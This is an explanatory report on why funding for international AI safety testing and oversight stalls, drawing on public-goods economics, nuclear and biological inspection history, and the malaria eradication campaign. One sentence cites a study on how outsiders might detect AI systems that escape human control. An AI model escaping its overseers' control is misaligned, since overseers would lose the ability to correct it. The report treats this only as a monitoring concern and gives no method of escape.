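# Political resistance and donor fatigue in the funding of international AI safety work

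## What is being funded, who pays, and what can stop the money

International AI safety work consists of testing advanced artificial intelligence, assessing its risks, researching safeguards, and helping countries that lack the expertise to do these things themselves. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, usually called laboratories, develop these models. Governments, philanthropists and the laboratories pay for the safety work, and nearly all of them are free to stop paying.

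Funding for international AI safety work faces two recurring obstacles. One is donor fatigue, aid workers' term for donors tiring of paying for a need that has not gone away. The other is political resistance, where a state or a laboratory refuses the outside scrutiny that the money would fund. Both are older than AI, and much of the evidence about them comes from foreign aid, the United Nations and military alliances.

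### The four activities

Testers give a frontier model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and try to defeat its safeguards. Governments fund much of this work through institute budgets, chiefly those of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AI oversight includes such testing, as well as inspecting advanced systems, reporting on them or setting conditions for them, provided that someone other than the developer does it. The money pays for staff and computing power but does not secure access to models, because the developer normally keeps technical control. Technical control is the power to decide who may examine, change, release or switch off a model, and who holds its weights (the numbers that training produces and that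 make up the model) and the computers it runs on. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that escape human control, suggests about $50 million over two to three years to establish an international monitoring body, a figure based on a comparison with similar organisations rather than a costed budget.

In a shared scientific assessment, experts from many countries weigh existing research and publish a common account of the risks. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that 29 national governments back it. However, the assessment depends on one country's institute, AISI, for its secretariat. The UN has its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to which the General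 Assembly appointed 40 experts in February 2026.

Safety researchers look for better safeguards and tests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), produced by a meeting of scientists, divides the field into development (building trustworthy systems), assessment (evaluating their risks) and control (monitoring them after release and intervening when something goes wrong).

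Capacity-building means paying for skills, data, computing power and institutions that a country lacks. A proposed $3 billion UN fund for AI is largely for this purpose. Money for AI capacity does not necessarily fund safety, so totals that combine the two are misleading. For example, a cluster of chips at a national university is capacity spending, but becomes safety spending when someone uses it to test a model before a ministry buys it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) matches the tasks an international body might perform to the aims each would serve. It gives widening access to AI a "yes" for spreading beneficial technology but a "maybe" for safe development and use. It gives safety research a "maybe" for safety and a "no" for spreading the technology.

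### Kinds of money and who can end them

| Kind of money | How it works | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contribution | Membership of a body obliges a state to pay a share set by an agreed scale | A member, by leaving or by not paying; the members together, by cutting the budget |
| Voluntary core contribution | The donor chooses the sum and the body decides its use | The donor, usually in its next budget |
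| Earmarked contribution | The donor chooses the sum and fixes its use | The donor, project by project |
| Replenishment | Donors pledge money for a fund's next period, usually every three or four years | Each donor at the next round, or earlier by breaking its pledge |
| Philanthropic grant | A foundation or a wealthy individual pays for a set term | The foundation's board or the individual |
| Company fee or contribution in kind | A laboratory pays for a service, or lends computing power, staff or model access | The laboratory, unless a law compels it; then the legislature |

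A large member state can withhold even its assessed contributions, which look the safest of these sources because states are obliged to pay them. *Cut to the Quick* (Hendra, 2026), a survey of UN finances by a former Assistant Secretary-General, reports that the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026 and that the United States owed $2.036 billion to that budget, including arrears, or 59% of the year's total. The United States has offered to pay a significant part of its 2026 dues if the Secretary-General carries out nine reforms, which makes the dues close to a conditional grant. This matters for reformers who rely on dues. The World Health Assembly agreed in 2022 that assessed contributions should cover half of the World Health Organization's core budget by 2030–2031, and MOPAN, a network that assesses the performance of multilateral organisations, expects the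 level of funding to stay stable even as members change. Members' shares can be recalculated after one leaves, but that does not help when a member stays and does not pay.

Most of the money for the UN's development work is earmarked. Core contributions, including assessed ones, made up 18.8% of the $45.6 billion that the UN development system received in 2023, and donors had tied the rest to particular uses to some extent (United Nations, 2025). Total contributions fell by 16% that year, and earmarked money accounted for 95% of the fall. This implies that earmarked funding dropped by roughly 18% and core funding by roughly 5%. But that was only one year, and core funding can also fall sharply. Hendra reports that core contributions to the UN system fell by 27% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record.

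Philanthropy is quicker to arrange than government funding and answers to fewer people. *Signals in the Noise* recommends it as the main support for a monitoring body, arguing that foundations plan beyond the next election and do not carry a government's national interests. The study acknowledges that a major funder can change its mind faster than voters can change a government. It also welcomes in-kind contributions from laboratories, but has a strong reservation about computing power, because a body that relies on a laboratory's computers is badly placed to judge that laboratory.

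### Resistance, fatigue and what resembles fatigue

Political resistance is a state's or laboratory's refusal to accept or pay for outside oversight because it would lose power, secrecy, profit or freedom of action. It may refuse even if it is rich and takes the danger seriously. Donor fatigue is a fall in a donor's willingness to keep paying for a continuing need. In *The Political Economy of Foreign Aid*, Bird (2004) described this pattern in the 1990s, when donors cut aid in real terms although poverty in Africa had hardly fallen.

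People use the term "donor fatigue" loosely, partly because a fall in willingness to give is harder to measure than a fall in spending. The charity Concern Worldwide's *What is crisis fatigue* (2024) treats donor fatigue, empathy burnout and compassion fatigue as names for the same thing. On a 2025 podcast from DevelopmentAid, an information service for aid workers, Raj Desai attributed that year's aid cuts to donor fatigue, wars, refugee flows, the fiscal damage of 2008 and growing support for smaller aid budgets among several kinds of political party. All of these may have contributed, but they call for different remedies, and at least five other causes can produce the same fall in spending.

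A budget shock leaves the donor willing to give but short of cash. The finance ministry cuts domestic programmes too, and the money comes back when revenue does. A change of government produces a cut that can be dated to that change, while donors whose governments have not changed keep paying. It can end a policy even if no one has tired of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives an AI example, though it concerns rules rather than money. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's 2023 order, which had required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government.

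When donors leave because the problem seems to have shrunk, their success is harder to recognise at the time, because the test is whether the problem stays small after they go. In AI safety, a year without a serious accident might reflect good safeguards or luck. If a rival crisis is the cause, the donor's total spending holds steady while the money moves elsewhere. The end of a crisis can also make fatigue look worse than it is if an observer starts the series at the peak. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states that keeps the official aid statistics, found that funding for the UN development system peaked in 2022, partly because of the war in Ukraine, and fell by 9.8% in 2024, when Ukraine funding fell by 19%. Finally, a donor may have concluded that the programme failed, in which case one would expect a critical evaluation before the cut, and perhaps new money for another route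 to the same goal.

The case for donor fatigue is strongest when pledges shrink from one round to the next even though the need persists, the donor's income and government are the same, and evaluations are respectable. Minutes or speeches in which officials complain that they have paid for long enough would strengthen it. The test for political resistance is whether the donor would pay the same sum to a body with no power to inspect. If it would, its objection was to the inspection powers.

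Funding cuts rarely have a single, clear cause. Official development assistance (ODA), the OECD's measure of government aid to developing countries, fell by 23% in 2025. Hendra attributes three-quarters of the decline to the United States, which had effectively closed its aid agency under a new administration. This suggests that the change of government caused much of the decline. But Germany's aid also fell by 17.4% that year, which the American election cannot fully explain.

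### Why states pay too little for safety

AI safety work may be underfunded even without donor fatigue or political resistance. The standard explanation comes from Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), who tried to explain in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* why NATO never raised the forces its members called necessary and why the United States paid so much of the cost. They treated defence as a collective good, now more often called a public good, meaning that those who did not pay cannot feasibly be excluded and one more beneficiary adds little or no cost. Much AI safety work is also a public good. If a British tester finds that a model will help a user design a pathogen, and the developer fixes it, people in every country are safer, including countries that gave nothing.

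Suppose, for illustration, that ten states each gain $0.30 from every dollar spent on a shared testing programme. Each dollar yields $3 in total, so the states should fund the programme together. But a state that pays a dollar alone gets back only $0.30 and loses $0.70. Each state therefore waits for the others to pay, and the programme gets nothing.

If one of the ten instead gains $1.20 from each dollar spent, perhaps because it has more to lose from an accident, it will pay alone, for a net gain of $0.20 per dollar. The other nine receive $0.30 apiece for free and have no reason to contribute, which economists call free-riding. The programme then depends entirely on one government's estimate of its own gain. If a new government puts that gain at $0.90, spending falls to zero, even though each dollar would still be worth $3.60 to the group.

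Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same defence costs. Big Atlantis values defence more, so the amount it would buy alone is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought, and Little Atlantis buys none. (The result is less stark if we account for free protection making each ally richer.) In their notation, each ally keeps paying until its own marginal rate of substitution, the money it would give up for one more unit, equals the marginal cost of that unit: MRS₁ = MRS₂ = … = MC. The group does best when the sum of those valuations equals the marginal cost: MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … = MC. A state acting alone ignores what each unit is worth to the others, so even a generous sole donor usually provides too little.

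The evidence was reasonable for its time. Across 14 NATO members in 1964, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of output on defence (a rank correlation of 0.49). In a sample of 97 UN members in 1961, larger economies tended to come closer to meeting their assessed shares or to exceed them by more (0.40). The foreign aid results were mixed, strong for 1960 but not statistically significant for 1962. Later history fits the prediction about size less well. Devpolicy Blog's *Burden-shedding* (2025) describes the United States as the largest aid donor but says it gave a very low share of its national income. The United States, the largest economy in the UN, is also now the UN's largest debtor. The argument about valuation still holds. A large state pays as long as it thinks the good is worth the price, and its size makes its departure more damaging.

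They proposed sharing the cost of each additional unit in proportion to its benefits. In the second example, the keen state would pay about 31 cents of every dollar and each of the others about 8 cents, and all ten would be better off. NATO already split the cost of pipelines and depots by negotiated percentages, and its smaller members paid a larger share of their income toward these than the big ones. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that the smaller members also gained construction income from the depots, so the percentages may not fully explain their larger contributions. Assessed contributions apply a similar principle, but there is no sure way to make a powerful member pay.

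Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Markets supply too little safety because companies bear the costs and cannot capture all the benefits. Research is especially undersupplied, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), because its costs come early and competitors also benefit from the findings. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might act as what Olson called a privileged group, one with members who gain enough to provide the good whatever others do, but warn that uncoordinated action could feed a race. They also caution that some safety work makes models more capable, which gives states a reason to withhold it.

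*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that governments have less reason to backstop losses from AI than losses from a pandemic or a financial crisis, because private firms drive AI development for profit and its outputs are not clearly a public good. The argument is sound, but it concerns compensation for harm that AI products cause, not protection against that harm. A product can be private while protection from its worst failures is shared, as with aircraft. The argument does support asking laboratories to pay more of the cost of safety work.

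### Paying and controlling

Some benefits of safety work go only to the country that funds it. A national testing institute gives its own government early knowledge of what new models can do, and on Olson and Zeckhauser's reasoning such private benefits make states more willing to pay. An international body offers less of this unless the donor can steer it. Olson and Zeckhauser note in a footnote that allies may trade money for influence. Those who get the policy they want then value the alliance more and pay more, while those who gave way value it less and pay less. The funding base therefore narrows as the main donor gains control.

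Hendra describes something similar at the UN, where a few major donors hold financial control through largely earmarked contributions and the countries most affected by the work have little say. At a meeting summarised by the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026), Angela Heucher cited research showing that earmarking measurably weakens recipient countries' ownership of the work it funds.

An AI testing body faces the same bargain, but the stakes are higher because its findings could delay a product or expose a military secret. A government that cannot control such a body has less reason to fund it and may fear what it will publish. If the government does control it, other states have grounds to suspect that the tests serve that government's companies or intelligence services, and they can withhold both their money and their models.

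## States that refused international inspection, 1946–2001

In January 1946, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Its proposal, the Baruch Plan, was the first attempt at worldwide control of a scientific discovery, and the Soviet Union refused it. Over the next 55 years, states accepted nuclear and chemical inspectors but never agreed on biological ones. The cost of inspection had little to do with any of these decisions.

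### The Baruch Plan

The plan began with five State Department consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired the group, which reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, so people called its work the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants first tried to design an inspection system and concluded that inspection alone would fail. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) pointed out that the steps toward atomic power and toward a bomb are largely the same, so only a government's good faith would stop it from using a lawful plant to make weapons. They cited an estimate that a single uranium-enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of any rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. The consultants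 doubted that able people would take such dreary work, and they expected Americans to resent foreigners prying into industrial secrets as much as anyone else would.

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, according to the chapter on its functions in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The Authority would also run all plants that made dangerous quantities of nuclear explosive, and do its own research so that its staff knew at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. Governments and companies could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. This would make cheating easier to spot, because an inspector who found anyone else running a dangerous plant would not have to work out what it was for. A government could still seize an Authority plant on its territory,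 but the consultants thought it would then need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat, which would give other countries time to respond.

Acheson's committee was concerned about American security during the transition to international control. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, describes how committee members pressed the reluctant consultants to add a section on stages. The consultants feared that this would imply distrust of other nations and make the plan look American-made. Vannevar Bush, a committee member who had directed wartime research, argued that the United States had sent its armies home while the Soviet Union had kept its own, so a handover in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. In the final version, the Authority would take control of raw materials first, then industrial plants, and explosives last. The United States would release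 its secrets in corresponding stages, and the plan set no date for it to stop making bombs. If the arrangement broke down midway, the plants would still be on American soil and the country would be "in a favorable position", in the words of the report's last section, which Atomic Archive reprints.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his mid-seventies whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch kept the Authority and added punishment for violations. The UN Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto enforcement action, and Baruch wanted to remove this veto for violations of the atomic rules. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.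 Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them unworkable. Removing the veto also reversed the position of the United States, which had supported it when states drafted the Charter because it did not want others to be able to order American troops into war.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first sign a treaty banning the bomb and destroy all existing bombs within three months, and only then settle how to supervise the ban. He rejected any change to the veto. *Atomic Energy Control* (Ashburton Guardian, August 1946) reports that he objected to an ultimatum to accept the American plan or have no convention at all, but agreed that some kind of control was necessary. Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic inspection of declared plants, but they refused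 to allow permanent inspectors in the country and proposed almost no way to find undeclared plants. Most of the Commission thought a ban without a control system would leave the countries that kept it at the mercy of those that broke it.

The two sides found it hard to agree on who should act first because neither could take back its first concession. The United States risked destroying its bombs, its counterweight to the Soviet army, and then seeing the Soviet Union keep inspectors out. Soviet leaders risked revealing their mines, factories and weaknesses to a rival that then kept its bombs. American negotiators promised to destroy the bombs once effective safeguards existed, but they never defined "effective".

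In December 1946, ten of the Commission's 12 members approved a report based largely on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not pass the Security Council against a Soviet veto. In 1948 the General Assembly endorsed it by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the Assembly had no power to impose it. The talks ended in November 1949, two months after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

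### Was the offer sincere?

Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) presents the plan as a revolutionary attempt to avert permanent nuclear terror, and good evidence supports this view. The consultants expected the American monopoly to erode within five to twenty years whatever happened, so it made sense to trade it for security while it lasted. Acheson's committee argued at length about how to protect the United States while the plan took effect, which suggests that its members wanted more than propaganda. The plan would also have put American mines and plants under international management.

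Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, and some of the evidence supports him. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. That month, with the talks barely under way, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Wu found that American planners gave very little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept. In 1947 Soviet negotiators suggested that the control body could take some decisions by majority vote, but the Americans did not pursue the idea. Wu blames Baruch for this, although by her own chronology he had already resigned. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance,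 and that AI proposals which lock in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals.

These facts are stronger evidence of indifference to Soviet consent than of a wish to be refused. Better terms might not have changed the result. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. According to cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he approved a proposal in November 1946 for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but it placed those bodies within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Molotov had suggested the proposal because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving out control. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. This is a recollection, but it fits Stalin's actions at the time.

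### Technology in return for inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, offered a more modest exchange. Governments would keep their own mines and reactors, and the Agency would help them use nuclear technology and inspect the assisted projects to check that they were not used for military purposes. Lilienthal's consultants had rejected a similar combination of national ownership and inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted it, partly because it did not restrict their weapons programmes.

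Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection (safeguards) of all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. These five do not have to accept safeguards, though all have volunteered some civilian sites. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so the treaty does not bind them.

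The exemption caused resentment. West Germany and Japan also feared that inspectors would expose their industrial secrets while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states escaped scrutiny. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspections.

For decades, inspectors mostly measured nuclear material at sites that governments had declared. Iraq exploited this to run a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. The inspectors learned of the programme after the Gulf War of 1991. The consultants of 1946 had foreseen this problem. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that choose to sign it.

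IAEA members pay for safeguards through their dues, called assessed contributions. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* lists planned total resources of €759 million for 2026, including a regular budget of €442.1 million. The remaining 42%, about €317 million, has to come from outside the regular budget. When it calculated members' dues for the year, the IAEA assigned €172.4 million to safeguards, or 39% of the regular budget. Poorer members get a discount on their share of this, an arrangement called shielding.

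Technical cooperation has less secure funding. It covers help with medicine, farming and energy, which many poorer members joined to get. Dues pay for the staff who manage it, but the projects rely mainly on a fund of voluntary pledges from members. Nuclear security, the protection of material from theft and sabotage, also depends heavily on voluntary money. It was the subject of the Nuclear Security Summits. Inspection, the part of the bargain the richest members wanted most, has the firmest funding.

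Even firm funding can stagnate. From the mid-1980s until 2003, the main contributors to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held its regular budget to roughly zero real growth, so it rose only with prices even though the Agency had more material and more sites to inspect. Members then agreed to an increase, mostly for safeguards, but have since returned to restraint. *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* kept to zero real growth. The 2026 budget has zero nominal growth, so it stays flat while prices rise. At 3% inflation, two years of a flat budget would reduce what it can buy by nearly 6%. In the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, European Union diplomats commenting on the plans for 2027 warned that repeated flat budgets amount to real cuts and called nuclear security "overly reliant" on money from outside the budget.

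A government that has not tired of inspection can support the IAEA, pay on time and still vote every year for a budget that buys less.

### The bioweapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, date the attempt to add binding measures to 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a 218-page compromise under which states would declare certain facilities and accept visits to some of them. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported using it as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced that the United States would not accept it even with changes.

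His main argument, in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that inspectors would have too little to find in biology. He compared the proposed protocol with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors. The ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses, but companies make them in a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive. States can declare all these plants, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could make weapons under some conditions. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, if not tens of thousands, and the number kept changing. Inspectors would visit a sample of a sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. He came closest to objecting on cost when he said that visiting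 every site regularly would take more staff, with rarer skills, than anyone in the talks was willing to contemplate.

He also argued that the protocol would expose defence secrets. The United States had the largest declared biological defence research programme, so it had the most to lose. A full declaration would reveal what its defences could do, while exemptions wide enough to protect them would also let a cheating state hide violations.

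Mahley thought company secrets were harder to protect than they looked. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it keeps costs down. A firm could restrict what visitors saw, but that might make it look guilty. A competitor or hostile government could also make a false accusation that the firm could disprove only by giving up the secret.

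Mahley seemed to claim both that inspections would fail to detect weapons work and that they would expose commercial secrets. These claims are compatible, because an inspector might see how a vaccine company arranges its production line and still not know whether the same tanks grew anthrax a month earlier.

Supporters of the protocol did not claim that it would catch every cheat. Mahley had defended American policy before a House subcommittee two weeks earlier. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley 2001), the State Department's account, also reports the testimony of James Leonard, a former American arms negotiator, who accepted that the protocol had clear imperfections but thought that completing it would still improve American security. The alternative was a treaty with no inspectors. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen 2001) objected that Washington had rejected both the draft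 and further negotiation of such an agreement, and called its claim to be the country most committed to fighting the threat a hollow boast.

The detectability argument is strong if inspection is meant to find a hidden weapons programme, but weaker if it is meant to make cheating riskier, since a government that must make declarations can be caught in a lie. The United States supported inspection in other fields, and Mahley reaffirmed its support for the IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention in the same speech. It objected to inspection in a field where it had valuable secrets and expected to learn little about anyone else's.

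Other countries share the blame with the United States for the protocol's failure. Some delegations wanted to delete the protection for company secrets, and some wanted members to abolish export controls, which Mahley said his government would never accept. Even without the American announcement, the talks might have failed later over these demands. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that diplomats suspected some delegations of rushing to endorse the text to "score cheap points" because they expected the United States to reject it.

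### When states let inspectors in

States accepted inspectors more readily when the inspectors had something definite to look for. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and chemical inspectors can recognise the relevant plants. Under their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases and stationed inspectors outside one missile factory in each country. Missiles are large and countable, so neither side had to open every laboratory to prove it had complied.

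That treaty was also reciprocal, and so is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which American companies and the American military must obey like those of other members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not reciprocal, but its non-nuclear members received other benefits, chiefly access to technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb. The nuclear powers accepted it because it exempted them. An inspection system can therefore survive unequal treatment if it favours the states with the power to block it.

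States accepted inspections more readily when there were limits on what inspectors could see. Before 1997, IAEA inspectors spent most of their time at agreed points in declared plants. This reassured companies and generals, but it also helped Iraq hide its weapons program. The Baruch Plan would have gone much further, placing foreign managers inside each country's most sensitive plants.

Timing also affected whether states accepted inspection. Most of the countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had no weapons programme to abandon, so they had little to lose from inspection. In 1946, by contrast, the Soviet Union was already racing to build a bomb and the United States was relying on its own.

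## Malaria eradication and the loss of its main donor, 1955–1969

In May 1955 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), committed WHO to eradicating malaria. The Global Malaria Eradication Programme lasted 14 years and eliminated the disease from areas where about 700 million people lived. But the United States, its main outside donor, stopped its special payments partway through, and malaria later returned to many countries that had almost eliminated it. *The Global Health System* lists donor fatigue among the reasons for abandoning eradication, along with insecticide resistance, local opposition to the control measures and the difficulty of eradicating mosquitoes in many environments. Whether steadier funding would have saved the programme depends on which of these mattered most.

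### A campaign with an end date

Mosquitoes spread malaria by biting an infected person and later biting someone else. Many rest on an indoor wall after feeding, so insecticide on the wall will kill them. Earlier insecticides had to be sprayed weekly, while DDT worked for six months to a year. The parasite takes time to mature inside a mosquito, so shortening mosquitoes' lives can stop transmission even if plenty remain. After a few years without transmission, few people still carry the parasite, and spraying can stop without malaria coming back.

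WHO's experts turned this into a four-phase plan, described in Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth's *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (2014). In the preparatory phase, a country set up a national malaria service. In the attack phase, which was meant to stop transmission by its fourth year, teams sprayed every house in the malarious areas. They could stop once there were fewer than 0.5 cases a year per 1,000 people, a limit the experts later tightened to 0.1. In the consolidation phase, health workers went from house to house taking blood samples to find remaining cases, and treated each one before it could spread. The fourth phase began after three years without a locally caught infection, when the ordinary health service took over and watched for new cases.

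The experts had a technical reason to hurry, since mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to DDT by 1951 and countries could expect more resistance the longer they sprayed. Greek experience also suggested that five years of spraying would be enough. Litsios (2020), in *The World Health Organization's changing goals and expectations concerning malaria, 1948-2019*, reports that WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, therefore advised finishing before resistance appeared.

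A deadline also made the programme easier to sell. Supporters argued that eradication would cost less in the long run than controlling malaria forever. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that a regional director of UNICEF, the UN children's fund, told its board in 1955 that a campaign would take four or five years, plus three of consolidation. According to *Researchers' perceptions of malaria eradication*, President Eisenhower told Congress in 1957 that eradication could take five years. American supporters also had a Cold War motive, since they thought malaria made poor countries more open to communism.

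These promises made it awkward to ask for more. WHO's *Malaria Eradication Programmes in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* (1960) reported that Tunisia was already planning a 15-year campaign, and said that the philosophy of eradication did not accept the word "failure". By 1962 WHO had recognised that surveillance needed health services that many countries lacked, and had added a "pre-eradication" stage, mainly for Africa, which Cameroon's delegate expected to last several years. Donors who had agreed to a short campaign now faced a long one. Litsios thinks frustration at the lack of quick results helped turn Congress against further funding, as did the growing appeal of family planning and smallpox control. This is plausible, but he does not quote any member of Congress giving those reasons.

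### Who paid

WHO opened a special account for voluntary gifts to the programme, separate from members' dues. Britain declined to contribute because it would already pay a share through its dues, according to Hansard (1955), the record of the British Parliament. By the end of 1959 the account had received little more than £4 million. A speaker quoted in Hansard (1961) said that about 95% of this had come from the United States and the rest from relatively poor countries. No other developed country had given anything. The American money came in three gifts of $5 million, $3 million and $3 million, according to Hansard (1960). The account's funding closely resembles Olson and Zeckhauser's example of a large state that pays for a shared good while others wait.

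The special account was only part of the American contribution. The United States also supplied DDT directly to some governments and was the largest contributor to UNICEF, the programme's other major international supporter. United Nations records show that it pledged $11 million to UNICEF for 1958, provided this did not exceed 52.5% of all government contributions. The programme's two main international funders were therefore less independent of each other than they looked. UNICEF's spending on malaria peaked at $8.8 million in 1959. In June 1961 Candau asked its board for continued support, and the board reaffirmed a ceiling of $10 million a year.

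Even so, governments with malaria often paid most of the cost themselves. Mexico paid 75% of its campaign's costs from 1956 to 1964, according to the historian Marcos Cueto, whose work is discussed in *Malaria eradication in Mexico*. Colombia paid 74% of its campaign's $41.8 million cost between 1957 and 1969, mostly for staff, while foreign donors mainly provided supplies and technical help. *Costs and impact of the Malaria Eradication Campaign in Colombia, 1957-1969* shows that spending there fell sharply between 1963 and 1965. Colombia's own funding partly recovered from 1966, but foreign funding did not.

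Sources differ on when the American gifts ended. Litsios says that Congress approved no more money for malaria eradication after 1961. Nájera and colleagues say that American contributions, which made up more than 85% of the special account, stopped in 1963. Both could be right if WHO was still receiving money that Congress had approved earlier.

WHO was already planning to replace these gifts, which weakens the case that their end shows donor fatigue. In March 1961 the British health minister told Parliament that the World Health Assembly would move the programme's costs into WHO's regular budget in steps, finishing in 1964 (Hansard). The United States would then go on paying through its dues. He also said that voluntary gifts were the wrong way to finance such a programme. However, Nájera and colleagues found that the loss of American money considerably reduced WHO's capacity to give countries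 technical help, which suggests that the dues did not fully replace the gifts.

### Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was the programme's model country. It had 2.8 million malaria cases in 1946 and 17 in 1963, 11 of them from abroad. A country could end the attack phase once it had no more than 500 cases a year per million people, and Ceylon was far below that limit. In April 1963 the government stopped spraying except around jungle areas.

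New cases appeared within months, and teams resumed spraying in the affected places. The country recorded 150 cases in 1964, and numbers rose gradually from 1965. *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* reports 800 cases between July and September 1967, mainly in new farming settlements and development projects. Travellers to a gem-mining centre and a religious site then helped spread the infection across the country. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* puts the epidemic of 1967–1968 at more than 500,000 cases, and other estimates reach 1.5 million. In 1969 the country registered 537,700 cases, according to *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño*. Only 58 people reportedly died in the epidemic, probably because most patients had a milder form of malaria.

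The government stopped spraying because the plan called for it, not because American gifts ended the same year. Some later accounts do say that financial support fell as cases disappeared. The more serious mistake came afterwards, when those running the surveillance system failed to react to four years of worsening figures and ignored three decades of evidence that the island's epidemics came in cycles. Scientists first found DDT resistance in Sri Lanka in 1969, after the epidemic had begun, so resistance is unlikely to have been the main cause. The country eliminated malaria in 2012.

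The epidemic influenced the World Health Assembly, which had asked in 1967 for a review of the programme. In its *Re-examination of the Global Strategy of Malaria Eradication* (1969), adopted on 24 July, the Assembly kept eradication as the ultimate aim but accepted that some countries could only control malaria for now. UNICEF and other agencies then moved their money to general health programmes. Between 1975 and 1994, foreign aid for malaria control averaged less than $20 million a year.

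### Why malaria came back

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, made the broadest attempt to explain such reversals. They searched medical databases for reports of malaria rising over more than one year or season where control measures had reduced it. From 208 reports they identified 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Two reviewers sorted every suggested cause into three groups, and a resurgence could have causes in more than one group.

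Weakened control programmes contributed to 68 of the 75 resurgences (91%). Conditions that favoured transmission, such as migration or new irrigation, contributed to 44, and resistance to insecticides or drugs contributed to 24. A shortage of money or other resources was involved in 39 of the 68 (57%) according to the paper's abstract, but 37 (54%) according to its results. Both figures are about half of all 75 resurgences.

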